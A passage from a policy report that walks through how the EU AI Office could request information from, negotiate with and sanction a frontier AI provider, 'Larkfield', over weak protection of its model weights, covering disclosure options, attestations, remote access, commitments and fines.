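People can also be independent sources. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. An engineer can report a forgotten copy even if the registry doesn't list it.

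### Why the request looks like this

Before the Office's powers took effect, Christoph argued that a request to all signatories would establish a baseline and expose gaps before they became accepted practice. In August, the Commission did not send a request to all of them and, Euractiv reported, skipped some providers it was already in close contact with.

For theft of weights, it seems best to request some items from all providers and others from one provider at a time. The Office could ask every provider of a systemic-risk model for the risk assessment, the audited locations and the number of people with access. These answers are short, and comparing them would show whether 140 people with access, for example, is unusually many or few. Logs, red-team reports and incident files take much longer to read, so the Office should request them from one provider at a time. If ten providers answered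 all nine items, the Office would have 90 answers to assess. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and probably only some of those 40 know how to read an access log.

Larkfield gets the long request because it claims to resist attacks by some states, and that claim needs more evidence. Other providers might claim less to get a shorter request, so the Office should ask providers with lower Security Goals why those goals exclude states.

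The request covers many subjects but limits the systems and dates. A request about the backups alone would have been easier to defend and quicker to answer, but in January the Office had no reason to single them out. The reply gave it a reason, so the second request can be much narrower.

Whether the AI Office should ask for raw records depends on what it wants to find out. Monthly totals are enough to show that fewer people have access, but finding a single improper copy requires the individual log entries, because a total would not reveal it.

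### Ways to disclose less

A full file on Larkfield's defences would attract spies, and the Commission can be hacked too. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes an attack that the Commission detected in October, and *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports a leak from one of the Commission's websites. Larkfield can ask to send less, but each way of doing so leaves the Office with less proof.

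| Method | What stays with the provider | Cost in proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sample that the Office chooses | Most of the records | The Office misses anything outside the sample |
| Redacted log | Names, server names and internet addresses | The Office can't compare entries with a known suspect or with addresses from another break-in |
| Answer signed by a named officer | The underlying records | The Office depends on one person's care and honesty |
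| Reading on the provider's premises | Every copy | Officials have limited time and can't return to the document later |
| Outside expert who answers set questions | The document, except for the answers | The Office learns only what it thought to ask |

A signed answer is worth more if the signer oversees risk and doesn't run the work being assessed. Measure 8.1 suggests that signatories give at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsibility for supporting and monitoring risk management, and that this person should not also run research or products. That executive has less to lose from an unwelcome answer than the head of the team that built Lark 4. The signature is mainly useful because it makes somebody check the answer. It doesn't expose the officer to a fine, since fines under Article 101 fall on the company.

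The wording matters too. An officer who writes "To the best of my knowledge, there was no theft" commits to almost nothing. The Office can follow up on a statement like "On 2 February I had my team search all outgoing transfers since August, and we found three that we could not explain."

If officials read a report on Larkfield's premises, Larkfield can give them a digital fingerprint of the file. The Office can use it in a later dispute to check whether Larkfield has produced the same version, without having held a copy itself.

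Larkfield could reasonably keep the details of its unrepaired weaknesses on its premises and redact the server names in its logs. It has a weaker case for replacing the log entries with a signed answer, because the August intrusion gives the Office a specific reason to look at the entries themselves.

### After an inadequate reply

The quickest step is a second request, limited to the follow-up questions and with a deadline before the September log entries expire.

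The Office can also talk to Larkfield at the same time. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. A meeting between engineers could clear up the missing log entries in an afternoon. A meeting is less suited to the refusal on foreign-law grounds, because the Office needs a written answer that it can hold Larkfield to.

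If the information remains insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for access through software interfaces or other technical means, but neither it nor the articles on requests and measures let the Office inspect premises. The EU's rules on foreign subsidies do allow inspections, and Sorainen (2026) describes an unannounced one at the online shop Temu in Ireland in December 2025.

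Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, remote access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access employees have. An expert with a researcher's account could check whether the route to the backups is still open, which the Office can't tell from Larkfield's closed ticket. Larkfield might object that Article 92 is for evaluating models, not testing networks. The Office could reply that the article expressly covers compliance with the provider's obligations, and that cybersecurity is one of them.

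The expert would also be one more person with access to the weights. Good candidates may be scarce, because the firms that know these systems best often work for the providers, and the Commission must consider any contracts a candidate had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

The European Commission can't order Larkfield to improve its security just because Larkfield gave a bad reply to a request for information. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level.

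The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised that possibility for extreme cases in September 2026. A recall is a poor remedy for weak security because it would take Lark 4 off the market but leave its weights on the same servers, so the threat of a recall may be more useful than the recall itself.

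In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. The wording is broad enough to cover an order to preserve logs or disconnect the backups. Larkfield could question whether an implementing regulation can create such a power, since the AI Act doesn't mention interim measures in these articles.

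Binding commitments would probably suit this case best. During a structured dialogue under Article 93, Larkfield could offer to require two approvals for every copy of a backup, keep its access logs for two years, and have an outside team repeat the February attack within 60 days. The Commission could make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It should insist on a date and proof for each commitment, because Larkfield may otherwise offer only another closed ticket as evidence.

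The last step is a fine. The certificate doesn't justify one, because Larkfield stated the certificate's scope correctly. If Larkfield withheld the log entries a second time, it would be failing to comply with the request. Whether its refusal on foreign-law grounds also counts as non-compliance depends on whether it tried to get permission. The word "repaired" could justify a fine only if Larkfield knew, or should have known, that the route was still open. Weak protection of the weights would be a separate breach, which the Commission would have to prove.

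Larkfield would have at least 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments Larkfield made under Article 93 or the Code. Larkfield could then appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.
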